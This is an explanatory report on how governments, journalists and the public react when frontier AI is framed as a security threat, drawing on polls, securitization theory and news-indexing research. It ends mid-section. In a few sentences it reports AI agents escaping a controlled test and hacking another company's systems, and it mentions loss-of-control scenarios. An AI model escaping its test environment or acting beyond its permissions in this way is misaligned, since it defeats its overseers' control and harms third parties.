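# How governments, the news and the public react to advanced AI as a security threat

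## The question and the background it needs

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since 2023, several governments have described these systems as a security threat, meaning a danger for defence, intelligence or cybersecurity agencies to deal with. Some officials have instead said the danger is exaggerated or invented. The public hears both views mostly through the news, and governments learn of the public's reaction through polls and elections.

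The question is whether people come to think an AI catastrophe is more likely, or would be more serious, when a government says that AI threatens security. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. If government statements have this effect, officials have some power to raise or lower public fear. If they don't, the fear comes from other sources, such as AI companies, films and what people see the technology do at work.

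In spring 2023 researchers and company heads signed two open letters, one asking for a pause in training the largest models and one asking the world to treat preventing extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased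 models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Three dangers under one name

An official who calls AI a security threat may have any of three threats in mind. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or design a weapon. The second is that a rival nation, in American debate almost always China, builds better AI systems and gains a military or economic edge. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop.

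A person can believe in any one of these and doubt the others. Someone who expects thieves to empty bank accounts with AI is picturing a tool that does what its user wants, and nothing in that picture suggests that the tool will one day refuse orders. American opinion shows a gap of roughly this kind. In October 2026 ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about a list of risks. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Even if everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, 40% of adults rated the hacking a high risk and the extinction something less. (The hacking item leaves open whether a person or the AI itself is behind the attack, so the match with misuse is loose.)

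In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. This forced choice doesn't show how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered the two separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

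People who fear a rival's AI also assume that it will obey someone, in this case a foreign government. In the United States, fear of China's AI tends to support faster development, while fear of losing control of the systems themselves tends to support slowing down. Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain from it, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. An official who calls AI a grave matter of national security may therefore mean that the country should develop more of it and do so faster.

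Someone who thinks nobody will be able to stop a sufficiently capable system has little reason to care which country built it. In the poll AP ran with the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose in September 2026, 73% thought safe and responsible development more important and 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. People's priorities may not exactly match their beliefs about danger, but these answers make it hard to treat "AI as a security threat" as a single opinion that people either hold or lack.

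So a government could convince nearly everyone that AI helps hackers without changing their beliefs about catastrophe. But a listener might also reason that a technology able to alarm the intelligence services must be more powerful than it looked, and become more willing to believe that humans could lose control of it. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

### Agenda-setting, framing and salience

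Communication researchers have names for the ways a message can affect people other than by simply persuading them. In agenda-setting, the more prominently the news covers an issue, the more important its audience thinks the issue is. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) traces the idea to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw and explains the effect by memory. An issue that has recently taken up someone's attention comes to mind more easily, and people judge by what comes to mind. For this effect, whether the news covered an issue matters more than what it said. Priming follows from the same mechanism. Voters who have AI on their minds, for example, are more likely to judge a president by how he handles it.

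A week of headlines about AI and hacking could thus make AI a bigger issue without changing anyone's estimate of the odds of disaster.

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular interpretation. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many texts include only some of these. Suppose that a new model finds thousands of flaws in widely used software, and three ministers frame the news differently. One presents it as a story about criminals and proposes restricting access. Another talks about China and asks for more data centres. A third blames the company for building something it does not understand and wants a pause.

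The standard demonstration of the effect is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants. Other participants chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, which was now worded as 400 people dying.

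Official warnings about AI seldom isolate the effect of wording. A minister who says that AI could help attackers shut down a power grid gives many listeners a fact, or at least a claim, that they did not have. If they then grow more fearful, they may be responding to that information rather than to the choice of words. Scheufele and Tewksbury complain that researchers often blur this distinction. They argue that comparing a message about an issue's financial risks with one about its social consequences mostly measures the effect of different content, and that if every such difference counts as framing, the word covers nearly all persuasion. The complaint applies to much of the research on AI messages, where a "national security frame" usually includes its own set of facts.

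A frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the reader because, as Entman stresses, what people already believe determines much of what they notice. Scheufele and Tewksbury conjecture that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably needs an attentive audience, though they found only mixed support for this at the time. If they are right, a distracted public will notice that AI is in the news again well before it takes in which danger the officials had in mind.

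Scholars use the word "salience" in two senses. Entman uses it to mean how prominent a piece of information is to an audience. Researchers who study elections and public opinion usually use it to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is what it means from here on. Salience in this sense is separate from worry, because people can worry a great deal about something when a pollster raises it and not think about it for the rest of the month.

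### Four things that pollsters ask

Headlines about public fear of AI draw on questions that measure different things.

The most common kind of poll question is about concern. In the Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" set a low bar for that combined 73%, because anyone who can imagine the outcome can say yes, even if they think it improbable.

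Questions about how likely an outcome is produce lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted by the American magazine The Argument in late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The ABC question about "high risk" gave a similar 33%, although some respondents will take "risk" to mean the chance of the event and others the chance and the damage together.

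Seriousness is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. Pollsters seldom ask about it separately from likelihood, perhaps because extinction hardly varies in severity, but the distinction matters for smaller disasters. A survey can separate the two by fixing the severity in advance. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated the probability of outcomes above a set threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that threshold between 2025 and 2030. These percentages need to be read with the threshold in mind, because a $100 billion loss would be a calamity for many people but is far from societal collapse.

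The other way is to use separate scales. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in Germany rate short statements about the future of AI. Each person rated 15 statements from a pool of 71, which included "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was within ten years and, separately, how much personal risk it carried. The two ratings correlated only weakly (r = 0.21), so differences in one account for less than 5% of the differences in the other. Personal risk is not quite the same as severity. (The survey also had an item on harm to society, but Brauner and colleagues dropped it from the analysis because the answers were so similar to those on personal risk.) Still, the result is a reason not to read a rise in perceived risk as a rise in perceived probability.

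Finally, questions about importance compare AI with people's other concerns, which is how pollsters measure salience. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections. The figure for the economy was 84%, and AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. AI scores even lower on open-ended questions, because respondents have to think of the topic themselves. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 1% of Americans in autumn 2026 named the advance of computers and technology, a category broader than AI.

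The wording of a poll question can also make it seem to measure how important people think an issue is when it doesn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll that asked 1,001 US voters about that spring's extinction letter. In the poll, 70% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but they could agree without ranking it above any other priority.

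Dana, an invented respondent, drives a bus and has two children. When a pollster asks whether she is concerned that AI could threaten human survival, she says she is very concerned. She puts the odds at 3% in her children's lifetime and says the outcome would be as bad as anything can be. The pollster then asks which issues will decide her vote, and she lists rent, health insurance, her son's school and crime on her route, but not AI. Her answers are consistent, because even a small chance of losing her children is a good reason for concern, while problems like rent need her attention now.

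Many people are like Dana, and a good number of them put the odds far higher than she does. In the poll that Jain discusses, only 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though, because people can care a good deal about an issue they rank fifth.

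Suppose that Dana hears an official warning and her 3% becomes 6%. Her concern was already at the top of the scale and rent still decides her vote, so a pollster who asked only about concern and importance would wrongly conclude that the warning had no effect. Conversely, if a month of headlines moved AI up her list of issues but her 3% stayed the same, anyone who reported that the public had "woken up to AI risk" would be mistaking a change in salience for a change in belief.

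### From statement to response, and back

The path from government to public and back has five steps: an official makes a statement, the news reports it, some of the audience change their beliefs, some of those people want the government to act, and officials respond. Each step can fail on its own. Editors may ignore a warning, readers may not believe it, and those who believe it may want no action, or none they would vote for. Officials may also not respond to public concern. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cautions that greater concern among researchers and the public may not bring a matching change in policy.

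The public also influences politicians, who read polls before they speak, and journalists, who respond to their audiences. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite a study by Zhou and Moy in which the public's framing of an issue substantially influenced the news about it. Influence can also be circular, as in Entman's account of the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. Leading politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and tacitly agreed not to discuss a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait. Reporters covered that argument, so negotiation got little publicity and won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. A poll at the time would have shown that the public agreed with its leaders, but given little indication of which had influenced the other.

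Outside events make cause and effect harder to measure because they can affect governments, the news and the public all at once. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies' calls for a slowdown were in the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed that news. The Straits Times reports that 39% in the same poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, that three-point difference may not be a real change. Even if it is, nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the hacking incident, the resignation, the companies or the politicians moved opinion.

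Researchers get around part of this problem with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read either a warning or something else. Both groups live through the same news, so a difference in their answers shows the effect of the text. However, researchers usually measure belief a few minutes after reading, in people who had to read the warning.

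## How governments come to describe AI as a security threat

In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling China the most advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. Officials had handled this trade mostly as commerce, through export licences, but now argued that the chips would serve China's military AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, counts the controls as a successful case of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

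Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory in the 1990s, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out its parts. Someone with standing, such as a minister or a well-known scientist, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value (the "referent object", usually the nation). The speaker adds that the matter is urgent and that ordinary procedures won't be enough. This is a "securitizing move", and it succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, bans or emergency spending. It can succeed even if the danger isn't real, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that governments can use the process to excuse authoritarian measures.

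A government does not always have to persuade the general public that AI is a security threat. For the chip controls, the consent of people in Congress, the chip industry and a few allied governments mattered most, and officials did not have to wait for voters to form a view. A government can therefore treat AI as a security threat for years while most people's beliefs about it stay the same.

People outside the government can also press it to describe AI as a security threat. In July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to national and global security. The government has not yet done so. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign with the campaign group ControlAI, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security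 threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Berger also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI, so even this campaign combines fear of the technology with fear of falling behind in it.

Attempts to present AI as a security threat can fail in more than one way. The audience may reject the claim outright, or it may agree that the danger is grave but oppose exceptional measures. In the second case, a prime minister can warn of extinction, win wide agreement and still regulate as before. *High vs. Low AGI* offers a reason why some claims meet more resistance than others. Engineers who work with a model every day weigh official warnings against their own experience of what it can do. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence services has seen a rival country's secret military AI, so few people have experience that contradicts warnings about it. If the same holds for the public, officials will find it easier to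 make people fear Chinese AI than the assistant on their own phones. The argument is theoretical, though, and the paper contains no measurements of what any audience believed.

Scholars call it macrosecuritization when an issue is presented as a threat to humanity as a whole. The spring 2023 letter on the risk of human extinction from AI presented AI this way, and the British government soon took up the same theme.

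### Britain from Bletchley to the Security Institute

At the end of March 2023, the British government published a white paper that called its approach to AI "pro-innovation". The paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. A week earlier, the open letter asking for a pause had raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement afterwards named "existential threats" among the risks, as Waite (2023) recounts in *Is Britain prepared to face the ‘existential threat’ of AI?* The extinction letter, signed by the same three company heads, came out six days later. The phrase had therefore entered an official British text through a meeting with the companies before the letter made it famous.

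Sunak quoted the letter in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, where he also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. But he told people not to lose sleep over it, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. At Bletchley Park the following week, the countries that signed the declaration, including China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Several companies agreed to voluntary government testing of their models before release.

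Britain went about halfway towards what the theory describes. The government gave AI priority, money and a public body of its own, and the declaration described AI as a danger to everyone. But the government took no emergency powers and banned nothing. In October, Sunak said that AI might end humanity, then quickly added that this was no cause for alarm.

Sarah Cheung, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, attributes the British government's change of approach to the power of ideas. In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), she finds that the government was responding to a perceived crisis after the release of generative AI models, and to the framing of AI as a threat to the public interest of humanity. She regards the ability to set the agenda for digital policy as a distinct form of power. In her earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the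 Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), she worries that "the public interest" is so vague that whoever defines it can justify a wide range of policies, and that attention to extinction can push aside less dramatic questions about how AI affects journalism, film-making and public debate.

The order of events fits her account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI and saw an opening for a summit. Waite describes leadership in AI as a declared government aim. Both explanations could be true, since a perceived crisis is useful to an ambitious politician, but we can't tell from the timing alone how much the warnings changed his mind. Britain also wasn't acting alone. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* studies the summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and reports from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as the first international initiatives on generative AI.

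In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign-policy officials. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse run jointly with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would otherwise stay the same, and it continued to study loss of control over AI. The government's public description of the danger changed more than the institute's work did. At Bletchley the danger had included AI systems themselves, but in Munich Kyle spoke mainly of people who would use AI against Britain.

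In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also repeated the letter's extinction warning in her annual address to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil mention the speech in a review of existential-risk narratives, where they describe how a niche debate became central to public discussion. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the harms of automated systems, is more critical. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he notes that a 2021 Commission document on AI risks never mentioned societal collapse. Seconds after repeating the warning, von der Leyen praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril believes the companies talked up future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms and from the AI Act, the EU law then under negotiation.

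His evidence for that motive is mostly timing, and he claims only that it is likely. The outcome also doesn't fit very well with the theory that the companies meant the extinction warning to head off regulation. In 2023, three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which included binding duties for the makers of the most capable models.

### Threat talk and risk talk

Officials who agree that AI is a security matter can still describe it very differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They tagged passages with thirty codes such as "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each occurred, and checked which occurred together.

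They found two ways of talking about AI. In threat talk, an enemy poses an urgent danger that calls for exceptional action. In risk talk, the danger is diffuse and lasting, so the response is monitoring and safety margins, much as with floods. Word pairings in the texts support this distinction. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times but never with "catastrophic".

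| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | National Security Commission on AI, interim report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to each body's job, since defence institutions exist to deal with enemies. Politics may also play a part, but they leave the question open. Most of the threat talk came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk talk from Joe Biden's presidency, although an order that Trump signed in 2020 leaned towards risk. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 statement by the State Department, did not treat AI as a security matter.

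Scientists mostly described the danger as one to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the one-sentence extinction letter as threat talk on a global scale, because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. They class the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk talk, because the scientists asked for international governance but not emergency measures.

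The study covers only 25 hand-picked texts, so it can show that both ways of speaking exist but not how common either is. Long reports also dominate the raw totals, which makes the percentages within each document more reliable.

A larger comparison across borders comes from Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They collected official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then had a program slide a window of 15 words across the texts and record which terms appeared together. For any two terms x and y, they calculated

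NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x and P(x, y) the share that contain both. The score is zero if the terms meet only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. From these links they built a network for each government and looked for the terms with the most connections.

The best-connected term in the EU's network was "high-risk", the legal category that triggers most of the AI Act's duties, and "safety" was closest to "health" (0.517). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, like a medical device. In the American network, "risk" was the best-connected term and "safety" was linked to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), which they interpret as treating safety as an engineering problem. The Chinese network centred on *anquan*, a word that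 means both safety and security, and the term closest to it was "stability" (0.242). All three governments say they want safe AI, but on this reading they mean different things by it, and agreeing on the word does little to help them cooperate.

The evidence is uneven. The strongest American result seems to rest on one mention each of "robustness" and "reliability". A single use of a word falls into exactly 15 windows when the window is 15 words long, and each of these words appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. "Robustness" shares 14 of its windows with "safety", and "reliability" shares 12. The European finding is much firmer, because "health" and "safety" share 715 windows, and the Chinese finding falls in between, with 128. Part of the American evidence is also out of date, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

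The two studies give quite different impressions of the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included documents from a defence-minded commission and found mentions of adversaries. The best-connected terms in Guo and Zhang's American texts include rights, privacy and automated systems. How alarmed the American government sounds to a researcher depends a good deal on whose documents the researcher collects, and how alarmed it sounds to citizens must likewise depend on which statements reach them.

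### Does the national frame defeat the global one?

In his 2023 dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears studied ten attempts to get states to treat something as a threat to all humanity. They concerned the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a legitimate claim to speak presented the danger and a way out, and states still did too little to reduce it. He found that attempts tended to fail when the great powers each put their own security first, because they then feared their rivals more than the common danger.

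Atomic energy is the clearest example. After 1945, many scientists who had worked on the bomb wanted an international authority to control the technology. The United States proposed one in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Neither side trusted the other's promises enough to give up an advantage, and an arms race followed. Efforts to address the ozone hole, nuclear winter, proliferation and biological weapons were at least partly successful.

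Buzan and Wæver suggest that people identify more strongly with their nation than with humanity because a nation has other nations to define itself against, which strengthens its people's sense of belonging together. Humanity has no such outsider, unless people come to see AI as one.

Critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner have applied Sears's argument to AI. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must build it before China does. The essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. His critics think such writing helps cause the race it describes. They argue that once leaders believe national survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is close behind, as the United States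 did when it kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed. The work becomes secret, and scientists who urge caution lose their influence, as many atomic scientists did. A rival that believes it is about to lose everything might even attack the data centres first.

Aschenbrenner responds that a lead would give a country time to make its systems safe. With a lead of one or two years, it could spend six months on this work, which would not be possible with a lead of two months. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether a government that has won a race in the name of survival would then slow down. The Cold War gives little reason to expect that it would, but it offers only a few cases.

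Sears shows that the national frame accompanied failure, but not that it caused it, because his definition of failure already includes an inadequate response. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other in 1946 for reasons that had little to do with how anyone described atomic weapons, and that distrust could have produced both the national frame and the failed talks. The cases he counts as successes also required the great powers to give up relatively little military strength. Armed forces used ozone-destroying chemicals for jobs such as putting out fires and cleaning electronics, but not as weapons, and the non-proliferation treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. Advanced AI promises a large military advantage, so in this respect it looks more like the atomic bomb in 1946 than like ozone-destroying chemicals.

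The best reply to Sears is that the national frame, though dangerous, is still the most practical place to start. Security agencies have money, technical staff and the habit of acting quickly, while no world authority exists to act for humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to biological weapons. States first dismantled their programmes out of national self-interest, and only later negotiated the convention that bans such weapons. The United States gave up its programme partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its enemies, and the rest of the world benefited. Similarly, a government that forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from terrorists. The biological weapons example has limits, because the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme.

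Researchers had 64 experts assess five national-scale threats from AI. In *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), they argue that Australia's existing regulators have most AI risks in hand but miss the ones that bear on national security. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, proposes giving AI safety and security institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, with the conditions for using those powers set in advance and subject to democratic accountability. This would let officials act faster in an emergency without letting them decide at the time what counts as one.

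Whether the reply holds depends on which danger the agencies have in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this matters more than whether a speaker talks of protecting the nation or humanity. An agency worried about AI-designed pathogens, or about AI systems that nobody can stop, will take measures that also help other countries, while an agency worried mainly about China will want to develop AI faster.

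### What security professionals fear

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 American experts, including current and former officials and military officers, for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Respondents ranked adversarial misuse of AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, first among threats to the United States, and 72% placed it in their top three. Automated disinformation came second.

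Many respondents also took the risk of much larger disasters seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the survey's press release, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing one by 2050. A third expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years, with no way to regain it. The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Among those who answered this question and also estimated the risk, 61% gave an estimate at or above the most they would accept.

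Like voters' lists of issues, the professionals' ranking is a poor guide to what they think is possible. If officials speak in public mostly about the top of that ranking, their audience will hear a lot about misuse and much less about the officials' other fears.

These figures describe only the people who took part, not the whole profession. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of AI and organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. But the survey could understate concern about AI, because several incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models happened after it closed. Tkeshelashvili is sure that these incidents would have influenced the results.

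Respondents also complained about their dependence on the industry. Some said that the government could not evaluate AI systems independently, and that policymakers struggled to tell promotion from technical fact. This dependence matters more because the companies have a stake in how officials describe the threat.

### Security as a case against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how treating AI as a security issue can work against safety rules. He criticizes the argument that AI will decide which country dominates, that rules slow developers down, and that rules therefore help the enemy. He calls the conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument in 2025, saying that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style regulation. Companies also used the argument in their submissions to the White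 House that year. OpenAI wrote that state laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sees a similar pattern in China. In 2023 regulators there dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept strict rules on content. He admits the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

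He argues that sacrificing safety for a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so giving up safety may bring only a short lead. But a small gap on tests need not mean a small gap in military use, where computing power and secrecy also count. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also warns that the language of safety will come to serve national security, leaving weaker limits on risk.

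Officials have used security to justify adding restrictions as well as dropping them. They cited it for the chip controls and for Biden's order, which used a law Congress had passed for the Korean War to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results.

Describing AI in the language of war may influence which enemy the public imagines. *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk about the words and metaphors people use for AI, argues that campaigners who use this language raise the stakes without naming a believable enemy. In its account, people then supply one themselves, usually a foreign state, and become receptive to companies that offer to win the race for them. Showing that listeners reason this way would take an experiment.

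Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Congress reasons to fear both AI and rivals such as China when he testified in July 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and argued that an American pause would hand power to the country's adversaries.

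## What the news reports about AI dangers, and what prompts it

Few people watch congressional hearings, so most Americans who heard about Amodei's warning in July 2023 probably heard about it from journalists, who decided whether to report it, how prominently, and whose response to include.

Journalists look for novelty and conflict, and they find both in AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) shows that articles about AI in Brazil come in surges, each set off by one clear event, and that the ten most prolific outlets tend to publish more at the same time. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes the coverage in three newspapers from 2020 to 2023 as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and reports that writers compare AI to nuclear weapons. Warnings about AI fit this kind of story easily, but so many people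 issue them that journalists have to choose which to report.

### The indexing hypothesis

Political reporters get most of their material from officials, partly because officials hold press conferences and hearings at known times and places and say things that reporters can quote. *Gatekeeping, Indexing, and Live-Event News* (Livingston and Bennett, 2003) uses the historian Daniel Boorstin's term "pseudo-event" for an occasion planned to attract news coverage. A summit on AI safety is partly a pseudo-event, though the delegates may also achieve other things there.

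In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett turned this dependence into a hypothesis in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. He proposed that journalists "index" their coverage to official debate, meaning they include roughly the range of opinion held by officials with power over the outcome. The hypothesis applies to leading outlets, such as national newspapers and television networks, and to everyday policy more than to elections. People whose views no official shares still get into the news, but usually because they have protested or broken the law, which puts them in a bad light.

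American networks reported on abuses in El Salvador while Congress was arguing about them. After a 1984 election there produced a president Congress could accept, the argument ended and the networks almost stopped covering the country, although much there had stayed the same. Bennett recalls bringing this up at breakfast with Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, who asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

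Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, ran a broader test on 35 American foreign policy crises from 1945 to 1991. They measured opinion in Congress from votes and speeches, and had three students rate 25 paragraphs per crisis from *Time* and *Newsweek* as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The more hawkish Congress was, the more hawkish the magazines were (r = 0.63). Zaller and Chiu admit that this can't show who followed whom. Members of Congress who want to be re-elected may adopt the press's position, or the same events may influence both. When they added cases from the 1990s, they found the press more independent of Congress and the president than during the Cold War, though not necessarily of officials in general.

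If the hypothesis holds for AI, news coverage of a danger should depend on how officials treat it. If they ignore it, leading outlets should mostly ignore it too. Scientists who warn about it would appear in specialist publications, or be portrayed in the mainstream press as protesters and eccentrics.

If officials agree that the danger is real, journalists will probably repeat the official description with little challenge. They would give little space to people who think the danger is invented or that the government is understating it. Any remaining debate would be about how to respond, such as how much money a testing institute needs. Official warnings would probably reach the public with the fewest changes under these conditions, though perhaps not very often, because agreement makes a dull story.

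When officials disagree, journalists can report a conflict with authoritative speakers on each side. Outside experts should also find it easier to get quoted, since some official already holds their view. A president who calls the danger a hoax while senators insist it is real may therefore draw more attention to it than if he had said nothing. If official opinion becomes chaotic, Bennett expects the usual pattern of coverage to break down and journalists to include people they rarely quote.

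The expectations about the amount of coverage go somewhat beyond the hypothesis. Bennett wrote about the range of views in the news, and Zaller and Chiu measured the news's slant, but none of them counted how many articles covered a given danger.

Bennett thinks journalists follow the people likely to influence the outcome. In a foreign war those people are in government, but the head of a leading AI company arguably has more influence over what happens with AI than most ministers do. Journalists who applied the same rule to AI would treat company heads much like officials and report their warnings even while governments stayed silent.

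Some news stories begin with an unplanned event. Livingston and Bennett found that such stories were becoming more common in international news, but that reporters still brought officials into them about as much as ever. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company. The reporter asks a minister for comment, and the article ends up full of quotes from alarmed officials, even though no official prompted it. Counting official quotations is therefore a poor way to find out what prompted an article.

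### Harms in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest count of AI harms in the news. The researchers gathered English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and could download the text of 42,853, from outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm and summarised each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

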